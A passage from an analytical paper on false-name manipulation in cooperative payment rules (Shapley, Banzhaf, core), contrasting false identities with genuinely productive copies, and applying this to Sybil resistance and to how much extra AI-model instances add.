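Under the Shapley value, A earns 1/2 without the copy. If A starts the copy but keeps one name, there are still two players, both needed to produce the total of 1 + q, so A earns (1 + q)/2. If the copy has its own name, C earns (2 + q)/3 by Shapley's landlord formula, and A earns the remaining (1 + 2q)/3.

The *capacity effect* is the change in A's pay from adding the copy while keeping one name:

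(1 + q)/2 − 1/2 = q/2.

The *name effect* is the further change from giving the copy its own name, with the same two workers:

(1 + 2q)/3 − (1 + q)/2 = −(1 − q)/6.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the copy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A's pay without the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's pay with the copy, one name | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A's pay with the copy, two names | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.667 | 1 |
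| Capacity effect | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Name effect | −0.167 | −0.133 | −0.083 | 0 |

The earlier tables showed only the two ends of this range: a redundant name, which has only a name effect, and a fully productive copy, which has only a capacity effect.

The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, but the total does not. If A first listed its one worker under a second name with no real worker behind it, and only later put a real worker there, the first step would lower A's share by 1/6 and the second would raise it by 2q/3. But to find out whether A gains by manipulating its names, we have to compare two reports of the workers A actually has.

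### What a false-name-proof rule has to compare

False-name-proofness concerns only the name effect. Yokoo and colleagues require that an agent using several names never receive more in total than it would by reporting the same skills under one name. They address capacity in a separate condition, which requires that an agent never lose by reporting more skills. Knudsen and Østerdal likewise keep capacity fixed by defining a merged player as worth exactly what its members were worth together in every coalition.

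Let P(W, k) be the most an owner can receive for a set of workers W by reporting them under k names. The condition is then

P(W, k) ≤ P(W, 1)

for every set W the owner might have and every k. It places no limit on how P(W, 1) changes as W grows.

A stronger condition, which is easy to adopt by accident, is that an owner with two names must never earn more than it earned with one. The two conditions agree for redundant replicas, because adding a redundant worker under the same name changes nothing, but they differ for productive copies. The stronger condition would limit A's two names to a total of 1/2 however much work the copy did. With q at 1, the group would produce 2, and the other 3/2 would go to C or to nobody. If A had a hundred workers under a hundred names and they completed a hundred jobs, their total earnings would still be limited to 1/2.

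Han and colleagues compare the replicas' total with the owner's pay in the original game, which is harmless because their replicas add no value. Burnat and Davidson also measure a provider's gain against its pay for the original data alone, but their list of manipulations includes augmented and synthetic data. If a synthetic example improved the model, any payment for it could count as a gain from manipulation. They limit their guarantees to a fixed pool of underlying data, but new examples derived from that pool can still be useful. The restated condition would compare the provider's pay with what it would receive for the original and derived data together under one account.

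### When a second name helps or hurts

In *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, Segal (2003) explains the sign of the name effect. Under the Shapley value and similar rules, two players gain by putting their resources in one player's hands if the other players make the two resources less complementary, and lose if the others make them more complementary.

Without C, A's two workers produce nothing, separately or together, so they are neither complements nor substitutes. With C, the two together add 1 + q, which is 1 − q less than the sum of what each would add alone. C therefore makes them partial substitutes, so A does better with one name, whereas in the split game C makes A's two skills complements, so A does better with two names.

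Segal also divides a merger into *exclusion*, which lets one player block the use of the other's resource but not use it, and *inclusion*, which lets the player use the resource but not block its use. Suppose A's original worker acquires these rights over the copy. Exclusion raises A's total by 1/6, because C can no longer use the copy when the original is absent. Inclusion lowers it by q/6, because when the original arrives before C, the original brings the copy's work with it, and C gets the credit for completing both workers' output. The difference, (1 − q)/6, is what A gains by using one name instead of two.

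The same number follows from a formula in van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*. The formula breaks a game into *Harsanyi dividends*. A coalition's dividend is the part of its value that the dividends of its smaller coalitions do not already account for. C and either worker have a dividend of 1, so the dividend of all three is

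(1 + q) − 1 − 1 = −(1 − q).

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members. A therefore gets 2/3 of the three-way dividend with two names, compared with 1/2 under a single name. A's share of every other dividend is the same either way. So in any game with one outsider and two names, the name effect is exactly one sixth of the three-way dividend. In the split game that dividend is 1, so A gains 1/6.

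When q is 1, the three-way dividend is 0 and names don't matter. *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2022) states this case as a general condition. If a player splits into two players who together contribute the same as before and have no synergy with each other, nobody else's payment should change. If q is more than 1, perhaps because two workers can catch each other's mistakes, the name effect becomes positive. A copy with q = 1.6 would bring A 1.3 under one name and 1.4 under two, so the owner of a genuine copy can still have a reason to use more names.

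Names need not correspond to workers, either. A could give both of its names access to both workers, so that C could get 1 + q through either name. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) studies such arrangements as *association agreements* and shows that in some majority votes with a high quorum, they weaken the two players who make them. The arrangement would also weaken A, reducing its total to (1 + q)/3. At q = 1, A would earn 2/3 instead of 1, although the same two workers completed the same two jobs. In the restated condition, P(W, k) therefore has to allow for every way of assigning workers to names.

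### Copies that an owner leaves out

Adding the two effects gives the full change in A's pay when it starts a copy under a new name:

q/2 − (1 − q)/6 = (4q − 1)/6.

Running the copy lowers A's total payoff whenever q is less than 1/4. At q = 0.2, the copy raises the group's value from 1 to 1.2, but A's payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.467 while C's rises from 0.5 to about 0.733. An owner who has to register every worker separately would leave this copy switched off, and the group would miss out on the extra 0.2. If A can report both workers under one name, it receives 0.6 and has a reason to run the copy.

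Running costs widen the gap between what benefits the group and what benefits A. If running the copy costs c, the group benefits when q is greater than c. Under one name, A benefits only when q is greater than 2c, because half of what the copy adds goes to C. Under two names, A benefits only when q is greater than 1/4 + 3c/2. With c at 0.1, these thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so letting A use one name removes only part of the disincentive.

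The amount each copy must add for A to benefit falls as the number of copies rises. Suppose A has m workers with a name each, and every worker after the first adds q. A's payoff then exceeds 1/2 whenever q is greater than 1/(m + 2). At q = 0.2, one copy lowers A's payoff to 0.467, two bring it back to 0.5, and three raise it to 0.56. The first copy removes the original worker's veto by giving C an alternative, and later copies have no veto left to remove. An owner who saw its payoff fall after adding one copy might stop too early.

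### The Banzhaf value and the core

Under the raw Banzhaf value, each of A's two names adds 1 to the coalition {C}, q to the coalition of C and the other name, and nothing to the two coalitions without C. Each name therefore receives (1 + q)/4, and A's total is (1 + q)/2, the same as under one name, so the name effect is zero for every q. The Banzhaf value gives each member a quarter of a three-way dividend, so A's two names together receive half of it, as a single name would. Han and colleagues list this property, called *2-efficiency*, among the conditions that characterise the Banzhaf value.

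A's second name still affects the budget. C's payment rises from (1 + q)/2 to (3 + q)/4, and together the three payments come to (5 + 3q)/4. That is (1 − q)/4 more than the group produces. With a redundant replica, the mechanism owes 1.25 out of a value of 1, whereas with two necessary skills under separate names it had a quarter of the value left over. If it scales the payments down to fit, A receives

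2(1 + q)² / (5 + 3q).

A then loses money again on the second name whenever q is below 1, and a copy must add about 0.175 before A profits from giving it a name.

The same conflict arises for other rules. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality in Cooperative Games and Networks*, proved that no rule can divide exactly the coalition's total value, give nothing to a player who adds nothing, and always keep two players' combined share unchanged when they collude.

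Equal division satisfies two of these conditions, and van den Brink notes that it is the only rule to do so while treating identical players equally. The model keeps the list of players fixed, so when two players collude, the one who gives up its resources stays on the list and still collects a share. If names can appear and disappear, equal division is not safe against false names, because A can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a second name.

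In the core, C and either worker must together receive at least 1. That leaves at most q for the other worker, so A's two names together receive at most 2q. Under one name, A can receive anything from 0 to 1 + q in the core. For q below 1/4, A's two names receive less in every core division than under the Shapley value, and less than the 1/2 that A would receive without a copy under equal treatment.

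Knudsen and Østerdal use the q = 0 game to show that if a rule ignores labels and always selects from the core, some players can gain by merging. Their next example shows that such a rule can also reward false names. Two players can each produce 2 alone and 5 together, so each receives 2.5. One of them then splits into three names, any two of which can still produce 2. In a core division, the three names must receive at least 3 in total, or some pair would leave, and the other player must receive at least 2. The only possible division therefore gives 3 to the player who split, half a unit more than before, even though the split added no resources.

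They also found a core rule under which a player never gains by splitting, but only for games in which a player adds more to larger coalitions and every player can produce something alone. That result does not cover this game, because neither C nor A can produce anything alone and, for q below 1, the copy adds less to the larger coalition.

### A rival in place of the client

The next example replaces C with a rival R, who has the same skill as A and sells to the same outside buyer. The value depends only on how many workers are active. In the first version, as with the two sellers of identical data, the value is 1 whether one, two or three workers are active. In the second, the value is 1 with one worker, 1.5 with two and 1.75 with three.

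| | Total value | A receives | R receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra worker adds nothing** | | | |
| A uses one name | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A adds a redundant second name | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| **Extra worker adds value** | | | |
| A has no copy | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A adds a productive copy, one name | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| A adds a productive copy, two names | 1.75 | 1.167 | 0.583 |

All of A's gain in the first version comes from the name effect. In the second, A's pay rises by about 0.417, of which 0.375 is the capacity effect and only about 0.042 is the name effect. The one-name figure is 1.125, the average of the 1.5 that A's two workers can produce alone and the 0.75 they add when R is already there.

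R loses exactly 1/6 in both versions, so one cannot tell from R's loss whether A has used a false name. In the second version, most of that loss would remain even if A used only one name, because A's second worker competes with R. A false name also does not always hurt somebody else, since a redundant one benefits C in the client game.

The rival game also reverses the incentive to make copies. A's capacity effect is 0.375, but the copy adds only 0.25 to the total. The other 0.125 comes from R. If the copy cost 0.3 to run, A would start it even though the group as a whole would lose 0.05. That may be a reason to discourage some copies, but requiring A to use one name would not fix the problem.

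If f(k) is the value of k workers, the three-way dividend is f(3) − 3f(2) + 3f(1), and the name effect is again one sixth of it. The same third difference appeared in the condition that Lee, Tang and colleagues derived for shell companies. *Profitability of a merger on networks* gives a related result for values that depend only on the size of connected groups. If the third difference is never negative, no set of players can gain by merging, at least on a class of networks that includes those where all players are linked to each other.

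Diminishing returns do not guarantee a positive name effect when extra workers are productive. Suppose a buyer has two jobs, each worth 1, and A has two workers while R has one. R alone produces 1, A alone produces 2, and together they produce 2, so their dividend is −1. A earns 1.5 under one name but 1.333 under two. Knudsen and Østerdal give an example in which separate names help. One, two and three identical players produce 1, 2 and a, where a > 3, and an owner of two of them gains (a − 3)/6 by having them appear separately.

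### Which theorems still apply

The impossibility theorems of Yokoo and colleagues, Burnat and Davidson, and Knudsen and Østerdal still hold. Each depends on only a few games with fixed resources, and those games remain possible when copies can be productive. Yokoo and colleagues' proof that payment by skill is safe against false names also holds if the list of skills includes both workers. But that rule pays A (1 + 2q)/3 even when A uses one name, so A can no longer avoid the loss by combining its names. If q is below 1/4, A gets more by hiding the copy.

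Part of the Shapley result in Han and colleagues extends to productive copies. Suppose the original game has diminishing returns, and A gives a copy its own name. If the copy is redundant, their theorem shows that A's total payment does not fall. The copy's extra output can then be added as a separate game, which has value only when both of A's workers are present. A's names never contribute negatively to that game, and Shapley payments add up across games, so A's total still cannot fall. A copy can therefore raise the group's value but lower its owner's pay only if the game includes someone like C, without whom A's workers are useless.

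However, the upper limit on A's total disappears when a copy does real work. With redundant replicas, A's total approaches 1, which is what one worker could produce alone in both versions of the rival game. A productive copy already brings A's total to 1.167.

Burnat and Davidson's guarantee for clusters needs restating when a copy does real work. If the mechanism discards a working copy as a duplicate, the guarantee's conditions hold only because A is paid nothing for the second job. If the copy forms its own cluster, their error bound counts its entire payment as value that left the correct cluster. At q = 1, that would include the 1/2 the copy earned by completing a job. The baseline for comparison should already include both workers' output in A's cluster, so that only a change of names can count as manipulation.

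The Banzhaf value's protection against larger numbers of replicas does not carry over to copies that do real work. Suppose C has two jobs, each worth 1, and A has three workers. Under one name, A has a raw Banzhaf value of 1. If each worker has its own name, each adds 1 to C alone and to C with either one of the other workers, and adds nothing to the other five coalitions. Each name then receives 3/8, so A's total rises to 9/8. Under the Shapley value, the same three names would reduce A's total from 1 to 3/4.

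## Whether a false name can be told from a genuine copy

Grouping by owner works only if someone has linked A1 to A2, and a fair test for manipulation has to start from the workers A really has. So far we have mostly assumed that both facts are known, but in practice the people running a mechanism may not know either.

The two accounts that submit identical data to C should together receive 1/2 if A owns both and 1/3 if they belong to strangers. A mechanism whose only inputs are the data and the account labels can't distinguish these cases, so it must pay the same total in both. That total will be off by at least 1/12 in one of them.

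Burnat and Davidson explain why fairness and resistance to replicas need not conflict. A rule can pay the pair of accounts 1/2 and divide it equally. If A owns both accounts, it gets the same 1/2 it would have earned with one, so it gains nothing from the replica. If two strangers own them, each gets 1/4, so the rule treats them alike. Proving a conflict would require a stronger condition about what owners are entitled to, such as that independent sellers must always receive their separate Shapley values.

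Agarwal and colleagues proved a different conflict, which arises when the sellers must also receive all the revenue between them. In the client game, C can receive a share too. If k accounts submit the same file, a rule could pay each of them 1/2ᵏ and give C the rest. Identical accounts then receive equal pay, and nothing is left over. A never gains by opening another account, whoever owns the others, because each new account halves the pay per account and at most doubles the number A has.

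Good rules therefore exist for a mechanism without information about who owns what. But no rule can recover a fact missing from its input, so if payments are supposed to depend on ownership, the mechanism needs other evidence.

### Identical reports from different sources

Bara finds the same obstacle when the question is what to believe instead of whom to pay. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a report on it is right with probability p. A second report agrees with the first. If the second is a copy, it adds nothing, and the probability that both are right is still p. If it rests on an independent observation of the same quality, the probability rises to

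p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

With p at 0.7, the correct answer is 0.70 for copies and about 0.845 for independent reports. The reports look the same in both cases, so anyone who sees only the reports must give the same answer in both, and in one case it will be wrong by at least half the gap, or about 0.072. Randomizing doesn't help. This is Bara's first theorem, and its proof uses the same step as the 1/12 above. Knowing how common copying is would allow a sensible compromise, but it would still be too high for copies and too low for independent reports.

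The theorem explains why wording is such a poor guide to origin, as Bara's two groups of analysts illustrated.

Bara also calculates how much a second report from the same source can add. In the model, a source contains an error with variance σ², and each reader of the source adds a separate error with variance ν². The precision of m readings of one source is

m / (ν² + mσ²).

If both variances are 1, one reading of a source has a precision of 1/2, and two readings of the same source have a precision of 2/3. No number of readings of that source can raise the precision above 1, while two separate sources, each read once, would reach 1. A second reading is like a copy that completes part of a job, since it adds some precision but less than a second source would.

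Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read invented memos and estimated a fictional company's revenue. Each memo's figures differed from the true revenue by a random error. One method combined the estimates as if they were all independent. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with a single estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. A second method, which accounted for which estimates shared a memo, stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, both methods' intervals contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time, so the number of estimates alone did not cause the overconfidence.

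The better method still fell short of 95%, partly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Its errors in separate readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. Adjusting for this correlation brought the score to between 94.0% and 95.3%, but Bara chose to test the adjustment only after seeing the simpler method fail.

Another experiment tested whether a program could count the sources behind a set of estimates by grouping similar explanations. Each set had four estimates, based on either one memo or four, with explanations in either similar or different wording. Changing the wording changed the program's count by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the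 pairs from the same memo.

Bara made this test deliberately harsh by taking the explanations from templates that ignored what each memo said, so the wording couldn't contain any trace of its source. The experiment shows that similarity can fail badly, but not how often it does with ordinary text.

### Weighting reports by distance

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses similarity for a different purpose, to stop an influence campaign from filling a news feed with variations on one message. Its rule needs only a measure of distance between posts, so it can be applied without deciding which accounts are fake.

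For a given radius, the rule links any two posts no further apart than that radius. Posts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts form a group. In the simplest version, every group gets the same total weight, which its members share equally. The rule then averages each post's weight over all radii from 0 to a limit α, which sets how far apart posts must be to count as unrelated.

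If two of three posts are 0.1α apart and the third is far from both, all three are separate at radii below 0.1α, and the close pair has 2/3 of the weight. At larger radii the pair is one group and has 1/2. If all radii count equally, the pair's weight is about 0.52. Rewording one of the two posts slightly would change this weight only slightly, whereas a clustering rule with a fixed threshold can switch abruptly from one group to two.

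Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on a campaign's total visibility that depends on the initial weight of the posts near its message and on how widely the variants are spread, but not on the number of variants. An attacker who wants more visibility has to write posts that really differ. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variants to a feed of 26 posts. With equal weights, the campaign took up nearly half the feed. Under the new rule, its share was comparable to that of a few independent posts.

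The same feed contained six similar posts from independent users, and the rule reduced their weight too. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable if the distance measure can't distinguish real agreement from coordination.

Their guarantee and Bara's protect different things. If the three analysts with separate evidence about a firm all wrote the same sentence, the distance rule would give them the combined weight of one post. The three who elaborated on one credit report could get the weight of three posts if their arguments differed enough. This may be acceptable for a feed, since readers gain little from seeing a sentence three times. But someone estimating the risk of default should give more weight to the analysts with separate evidence.

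Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open. A platform could compare how accounts behave instead of what they post, and the weights would then reflect evidence about who controls the accounts. But the weighting rule would depend on the distance measure for that evidence, so it would be no more reliable than the measure.

### Capacity and ownership need different evidence

C can expose a false copy only by calling on both names at once, as under the second view. If A1 and A2 each finish a full-time job on time, the group has the capacity for two such jobs.

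*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a system must test identities simultaneously. If it tests them one after another, a single machine can present any number of identities and pass every test by reusing the same resources. Douceur describes simultaneous tests of three resources. A tester can set each identity a different computational puzzle, give each a large amount of unique data to store, or accept only replies that arrive within a short time.

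Even these tests don't establish that two identities belong to different parties. Douceur also proved that a participant with g times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as g participants. Bazzi and Konjevod add that if one of two identities sits on a corrupt machine with unlimited resources, no test can prove that the two are distinct without further information.

This is a serious failure for Douceur, who wants to spread work over independent parties so that no single party can corrupt it. It matters less for measuring what a coalition can produce. If A has one fast machine that completes two jobs at once, C gets two jobs done, and the value of the coalition is 2. The test measures capacity correctly but doesn't identify who owns it.

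A could cheat by renting a second machine for the test and returning it afterwards. Douceur suggests repeating storage tests to catch this, but the test data would take up most of a participant's storage. Testing with jobs is more convenient, because C can use real work as the test if it has enough to keep both names busy. If it has less work than that, it doesn't need a second worker.

Account records are better evidence of who owns a set of agents than of whether each name has a working agent behind it. Wiz's security review *Hacking Moltbook* examined a social network for AI agents that had 1.5 million registered agents. Its database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots." The ratio is good evidence of common ownership, but it doesn't show whether a typical owner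 had 88 working agents or one short program that had registered 88 names. Anyone could have written such a program, because the site didn't limit registrations.

Public registries of agents have a similar gap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, and found that most of the registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents. The registry doesn't mark which are which. It stops owners from rating their own agents, but it identifies owners by wallet, so an owner can get around this by funding a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

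Records of origin can show that one dataset came from another, which helps a mechanism group them. Bara points out that these records can't rule out an unrecorded common source, and that participants have a reason to hide their sources if independent evidence earns more. Even a complete record wouldn't settle the question of capacity, because C could learn from it that A2 is a copy of A1 and still not know whether A2 has its own processor.

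We can't answer either question by checking whether the outputs are similar, because two strangers who do the same job well can produce results as alike as those of one worker using two names.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls the problem of identifying distinct AI agents unsolved, partly because copying an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing. It suggests model fingerprints, statements from the operator, and operator deposits as possible evidence. A fingerprint can show that two agents run the same model, but not that they have the same owner, since unrelated people use the same models. An operator's statement can help establish ownership if it is true. A deposit doesn't identify anyone, but requiring one for each name makes it expensive to use many names.

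### Charging for names

A fee for each name can deter owners from adding false names while leaving genuine copies profitable, without anyone having to check which is which. In the rival example, where A and R sell the same skill to an outside buyer, A gains 1/6 by adding a false name. If instead every worker is fully productive, so that one, two and three workers produce 1, 2 and 3, a genuine copy raises A's earnings from 1 to 2. A fee of 0.2 per name makes the false name unprofitable but still leaves A a gain of 0.8 from the genuine copy.

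The example works because the two gains are far apart, which isn't always true. The table applies the same fee to other cases, in which each worker must have its own name and running a copy costs nothing.

| A's second name | Added to the group's value | A's gain before the fee | Does A still use it with a fee of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name against a rival, project worth 1 | 0 | 0.167 | No |
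| Fully productive copy against a rival | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| False name against a rival, project worth 6 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Split of two necessary skills, with client C | 0 | 0.167 | No |
| Copy that completes half a job for C | 0.5 | 0.167 | No |
| Copy that completes a full job for C | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

A false name in the larger project gains exactly as much as the productive copy, so no fixed fee can separate them. Charging a percentage of the project's value would solve this, but the mechanism would have to know the value and charge again for each project. Otherwise A could pay 0.2 once and recover it after two projects worth 1 each.

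In the client game, A gains 1/6 both from a split that adds nothing and from a copy that adds half a job, so any fee that stops the split, including a percentage, also stops the copy. Letting owners list several workers under one name helps here. A can then add the half-productive copy without paying for a second name and gain 0.25, while the split still costs a fee.

Burnat and Davidson work out how many names an owner will open when each one has a price. If a project worth 1 needs all of n players and one of them already uses k names, one more name brings that player

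(n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)].

Redundant replicas among n identical sellers follow the same formula. With two players, the gains from successive extra names are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. At a fee of 0.06 per extra name, A would stop at three names, collecting 3/4 of the value and paying 0.12 in fees. The first extra name brings the largest gain, which is at most 1/6 for any number of players, so a fee above 1/6 of the project's value would prevent all manipulation of this kind.

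Productive copies don't follow this pattern. In the earlier example where each of A's copies adds 0.2 to the group's value, the first separately named copy lowers A's pay, and later ones raise it by increasing amounts that never reach 0.1. With a fee of 0.2, A would therefore never start any of them.

For large markets that set prices, *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* derives a cost that is high enough to deter manipulation. An owner with k of the n identities in the market must pay at least

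k × K × n^(−1/2 + ε) + B × k/n,

where ε is a small positive number. The first term covers what the identities could gain by misreporting what they want, and the second covers what the owner could gain by moving prices. K and B are constants that depend on the market. If both are 1 and we ignore ε, the cost per identity is 0.11 in a market of 100 identities and about 0.01 in a market of 10,000. A fee that small would deter few productive copies, so fees should separate the two best where there are many participants.

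The result assumes that prices respond smoothly to changes in what people report, and whoever sets the fee has to estimate K and B. The paper also defines every additional identity of one owner as a Sybil, even one that brings new goods to the market, but its bound covers only the gains from misreporting and moving prices. An owner whose second identity brings something valuable could therefore pay the fee and still profit.

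*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation, at a cost of $0.0027 on the Base blockchain, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. Prices this low would deter hardly anyone who expects to be paid even a dollar.

Raising the price of a name takes money from honest participants. The mechanism has to charge for every name because it can't identify which ones are a participant's second. If five unrelated sellers with identical data share a revenue of 1, each earns 1/5, and a fee of 0.2 takes all of it. Waiving the fee for each participant's first name would require the evidence of ownership that the fee was supposed to make unnecessary.

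*AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments between AI agents, limits what extra identities can obtain instead of raising their price. Agents in a network extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and someone who creates new identities can't increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to their part of the network. The limit is the same whether or not the new identities do any work, so the owner of a productive copy also has to wait for honest agents to extend more trust.

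## What another instance of an AI model adds, and who it is

Anyone who can run a language model once can usually run it many times. Each running copy, or *instance*, has its own task and its own memory of the work so far. Two instances of one model are at least as alike as A's two workers, so their similarity doesn't determine whether the second one counts for anything. That depends on q, the amount the second worker adds when the first produces 1.

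Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that vary the number of instances imply values of q from nearly 1 to below 0. Most of the variation comes from whether the instances can divide the work or must all answer the same question.

### Work that divides into parts

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave coding projects to teams of one to five instances of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Every project had twenty subtasks and came in three versions. In the parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before. In the serial version, sixteen depended on others.

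Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers with several processors, limits how much a team can gain. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and there are s workers, the speedup is at most

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

If C has one project at a time and pays in proportion to how fast the team finishes it, then q is the speedup from two instances, minus 1.

| Version | Share that can run in parallel | Highest speedup with two instances | Highest q | Highest speedup with five instances |
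|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Serial | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.19 |

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, parallel projects gained the most, with a typical speedup of 2.19, and serial projects gained almost nothing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit even on parallel projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to it.

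When the instances chose their own subtasks, the median speedup across all projects was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for assigned work, so a typical self-organising team was slower than one instance working alone. Instances edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organising teams did lose less time waiting for slow members, since a faster instance could pick up unfinished work, but not enough to make up for these problems. The same model on the same projects can therefore have a positive or a negative q, depending on who assigns the work.

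Extra instances also cost money. On serial projects with assigned work, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, to work 1.13 times as fast. Even if tokens were free, a second worker with its own name would lower A's pay in the client game whenever q is below 1/4, and no second instance on a serial project can reach 1/4.

But the serial projects limit q only because both instances are working on the same project. If C had a queue of unrelated projects, the second instance could start the next project while the first instance was still busy. It would add as much as the first instance, no matter how serial each project was.

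Adding an instance usually adds computing power as well. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage when they compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They gave each team the same maximum total number of steps as a single agent, so each team member had fewer. A team in this experiment is like A's split because it spreads one budget over several agents.

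In the split game, we assumed that spreading resources over two names leaves the value at 1. Here, spreading them over several agents raised the value on one task and lowered it on another. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.349 and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task set in Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568 and a team whose members didn't communicate scored 0.170. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, but a team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

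On real software bugs, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15%. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average. Teams tended to do worse where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds for newer models, teams will lose their advantage on some of these tasks as single agents improve.

None of these gains requires more than one name. A can run four instances under a single account, let them divide the work, and report the result as its own. A mechanism can credit A for a good division of labour without counting the instances as four players.

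### Several answers to one question

C sometimes needs a single answer rather than twenty pieces of work. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each instance is right 70% of the time. With two instances, if C can't check their answers, it can only toss a coin when they disagree. C is then right 70% of the time overall, the same as with one instance, so q is 0. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if the three always agree.

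Instances of one model are usually much closer to always agreeing. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth only

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which grew out of a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. It also tested an obvious remedy, telling the instances to use different problem-solving strategies, and found that it didn't work.

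In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how this effective team size changes as teams grow to 30 members. In the main experiment, instances of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. The researchers calculated the effective size from how much the final answers varied and estimated the limit it approaches as the team grows. They also tried teams that mixed three models from different companies.

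| Questions | Limit with one model | Limit with three models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Discussion was part of the cause on the word problems, where it raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. When instances only reconsidered their own answers, a team of 30 had an effective size of about 6. But much of that extra variety came from different wrong numbers. When the researchers counted only whether answers were right or wrong, these teams also reached a limit.

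With more capable models, several instances came even closer to counting as one. The limit fell to about 1.0 on both multiple-choice tests with a version of Qwen2.5 more than four times as large. Five instances of a model that reasons at length before answering had an effective size of 1.02. Instances that are usually right will naturally agree, so a low effective size isn't a defect in itself, but it leaves little for another instance to add.

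Effective size measures variety, and a team can become more accurate without becoming more varied. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28%. But teams whose members reviewed only their own answers gained at least as much as teams that debated, so the gain didn't come from seeing what the other instances had written.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared identical and mixed teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. They used three small models and sometimes gave agents different personas, such as a mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results when agents voted.

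| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents. Personas alone made little difference to the best score, which is consistent with the failure of different strategies in the mathematics competition. The advantage of mixed teams may be somewhat overstated, because the score for identical agents is an average over three models, while a mixed team can benefit from including the strongest one.

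*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing ways of choosing among the same 12 answers, all from one large model. Choosing by agreement across different models beat taking the most common answer by 0.5 to 20 percentage points across seven benchmarks. Another model can therefore add something as a judge even when it contributes no answers.

Different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models. When both members of a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed the same legal question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models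 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't pick out the correct answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same obstacle in ten leading agents tested on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Extra attempts brought no consistent gain because the agents often failed to recognise which attempt had succeeded.

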